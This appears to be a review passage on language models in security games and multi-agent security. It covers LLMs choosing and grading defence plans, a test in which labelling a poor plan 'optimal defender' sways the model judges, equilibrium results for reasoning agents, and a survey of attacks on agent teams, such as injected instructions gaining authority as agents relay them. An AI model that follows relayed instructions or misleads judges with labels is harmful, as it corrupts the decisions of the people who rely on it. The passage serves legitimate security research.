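Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, gave four language models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1) a Stackelberg problem with the defender as leader. The problem covered seven attack graphs, each with a target such as a company's payment system. The model selects security controls within a budget to make some steps harder, and the attacker then takes the route with the highest chance of success. Two strong controls on one route are therefore useless if another route stays open. The models saw ratings such as "high" or "medium" for each control, while an exact solver used numbers.

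The models' plans came close to the solver's on the four graphs with the simplest structure but were clearly worse on the larger graphs. The same four models then rated all the plans from 1 to 6 without knowing who had made them. They gave the optimal plan 4.82 on average, the models' own plans between 4.29 and 4.63, and a deliberately poor plan 1.76. Their judgement got worse as the graphs became more complex. The rank correlation between a plan's risk and its score weakened from −0.87 on the simplest graph to −0.27 on the largest, where −1 would mean perfect agreement.

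The scores changed considerably when Malacaria and Zhang labelled the poor plan "optimal defender" and left the optimal plan anonymous, as the table shows.

| Instructions to the judging models | Mean score of mislabelled poor plan | Mean score of anonymous optimal plan | Cases in which the poor plan scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by a stated definition of risk | 3.44 | 4.82 | 26% |
| Judge by general strengths and weaknesses | 4.40 | 4.59 | 43% |
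| The same, with numerical scores | 5.30 | 4.74 | 71% |

The graph given to the models contained enough information to identify the poor plan. An exact definition of risk reduced the effect of the label but did not remove it. These tests covered how models rate plans, so they don't show that a label changes the plans models write. Newer models may also be harder to mislead.

Other tests suggest that the models did use the graph. Replacing the controls' familiar names with labels such as "control_1" barely changed the scores. When the researchers also removed the graph, the models gave their highest score, 5.42, to a plan that bought the most effective controls regardless of where they applied. In one case, the judges preferred a plan built around payment encryption, although it covered the routes in the graph poorly. That counts as an error in the model, but encryption is widely recommended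 for real payment systems, and the graph may have left out part of its value.

The models were more dependable when they wrote a program to solve the problem. On 36 randomly generated graphs, whenever a program finished, it found an optimal plan. ChatGPT's program ran out of time on one graph and Gemini's on seven. A defender can therefore have a model write the solver rather than rely on the model's opinion of the result.

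### When reasoning agents approach equilibrium

In other experiments, language models often depart from equilibrium play, and small changes in wording can alter their choices. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) argues that repeated play can correct this without special training. Each agent in Kang's model keeps a probability distribution over its opponents' possible strategies and updates it after every round. It then samples one possibility from this distribution and plans its response. Kang proves that, along the path play actually takes, such agents eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The result also covers agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy experience.

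The proof requires that each agent initially gives some weight to its opponents' true behaviour, so an opponent can still surprise the agent with a strategy the agent has ruled out. It also excludes games like rock-paper-scissors, in which every player would suffer from openly committing to a single action. These include simple patrol games and the earlier game in which a defender can monitor only one of two servers, so the theorem applies least where security depends on being unpredictable.

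Kang also simulated five repeated games with the language model Qwen 3.5-27B and reports that the results matched the theory. Agents that only predicted the next move could reach an equilibrium of the single-round game but could not sustain cooperation that depended on future rewards. The agents that could sustain it followed an explicit procedure for inferring strategies and comparing plans. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the procedure than for how a model behaves when given only the rules of a game.

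Outside such games, nobody can list everything an agent might do. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents communicating in ordinary language choose from an open-ended set of messages. Defenders of these systems can't compute an exact security strategy, because that requires a list of the opponent's actions.

### Teams of language models

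Companies can connect language-model agents into teams that exchange messages, share memory and delegate tasks. In *SoK* (September 2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues reviewed 197 works on the security of such teams. Some of the failures they describe cannot occur in a single agent. For example, individually true reports can lead a group to a false conclusion, and an outside instruction can gain authority as one trusted agent passes it to another. Agents built on the same model or fed by the same source may also agree without providing independent evidence.

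Of the 44 works in the review that mainly evaluate security, 42 use teams with fixed membership, and the other two allow only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. Many of the 44 use invented tasks with fixed roles, and ten use deception games or negotiations. None therefore tests a system in which agents from independent organisations join and leave, although an agent would know least about the others' goals in such a system.

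Few of the evaluations establish that teamwork causes the failure. Twenty-one test whether a weakness of single agents persists or gets worse in a team, but only six compare the team with a single agent. Attack success rates are also hard to compare across works, because one may count compromised messages and another compromised runs.

Yang, Xu and colleagues caution that a weakness shown in a benchmark is not necessarily common in deployed systems. The benchmarks show that certain failures are possible, but not how often they happen in use.

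Defences tested on a fixed team may also stop working in one whose membership can change. Classical methods for reaching agreement despite dishonest members work only if fewer than a third are dishonest, so a team of seven can tolerate two but not three. If agents can create new agents, an attacker's share of the team can grow during a task. The guarantee then depends on who controls which agents join and whether the system can remove the agents, permissions and stored information that a dishonest member leaves behind.
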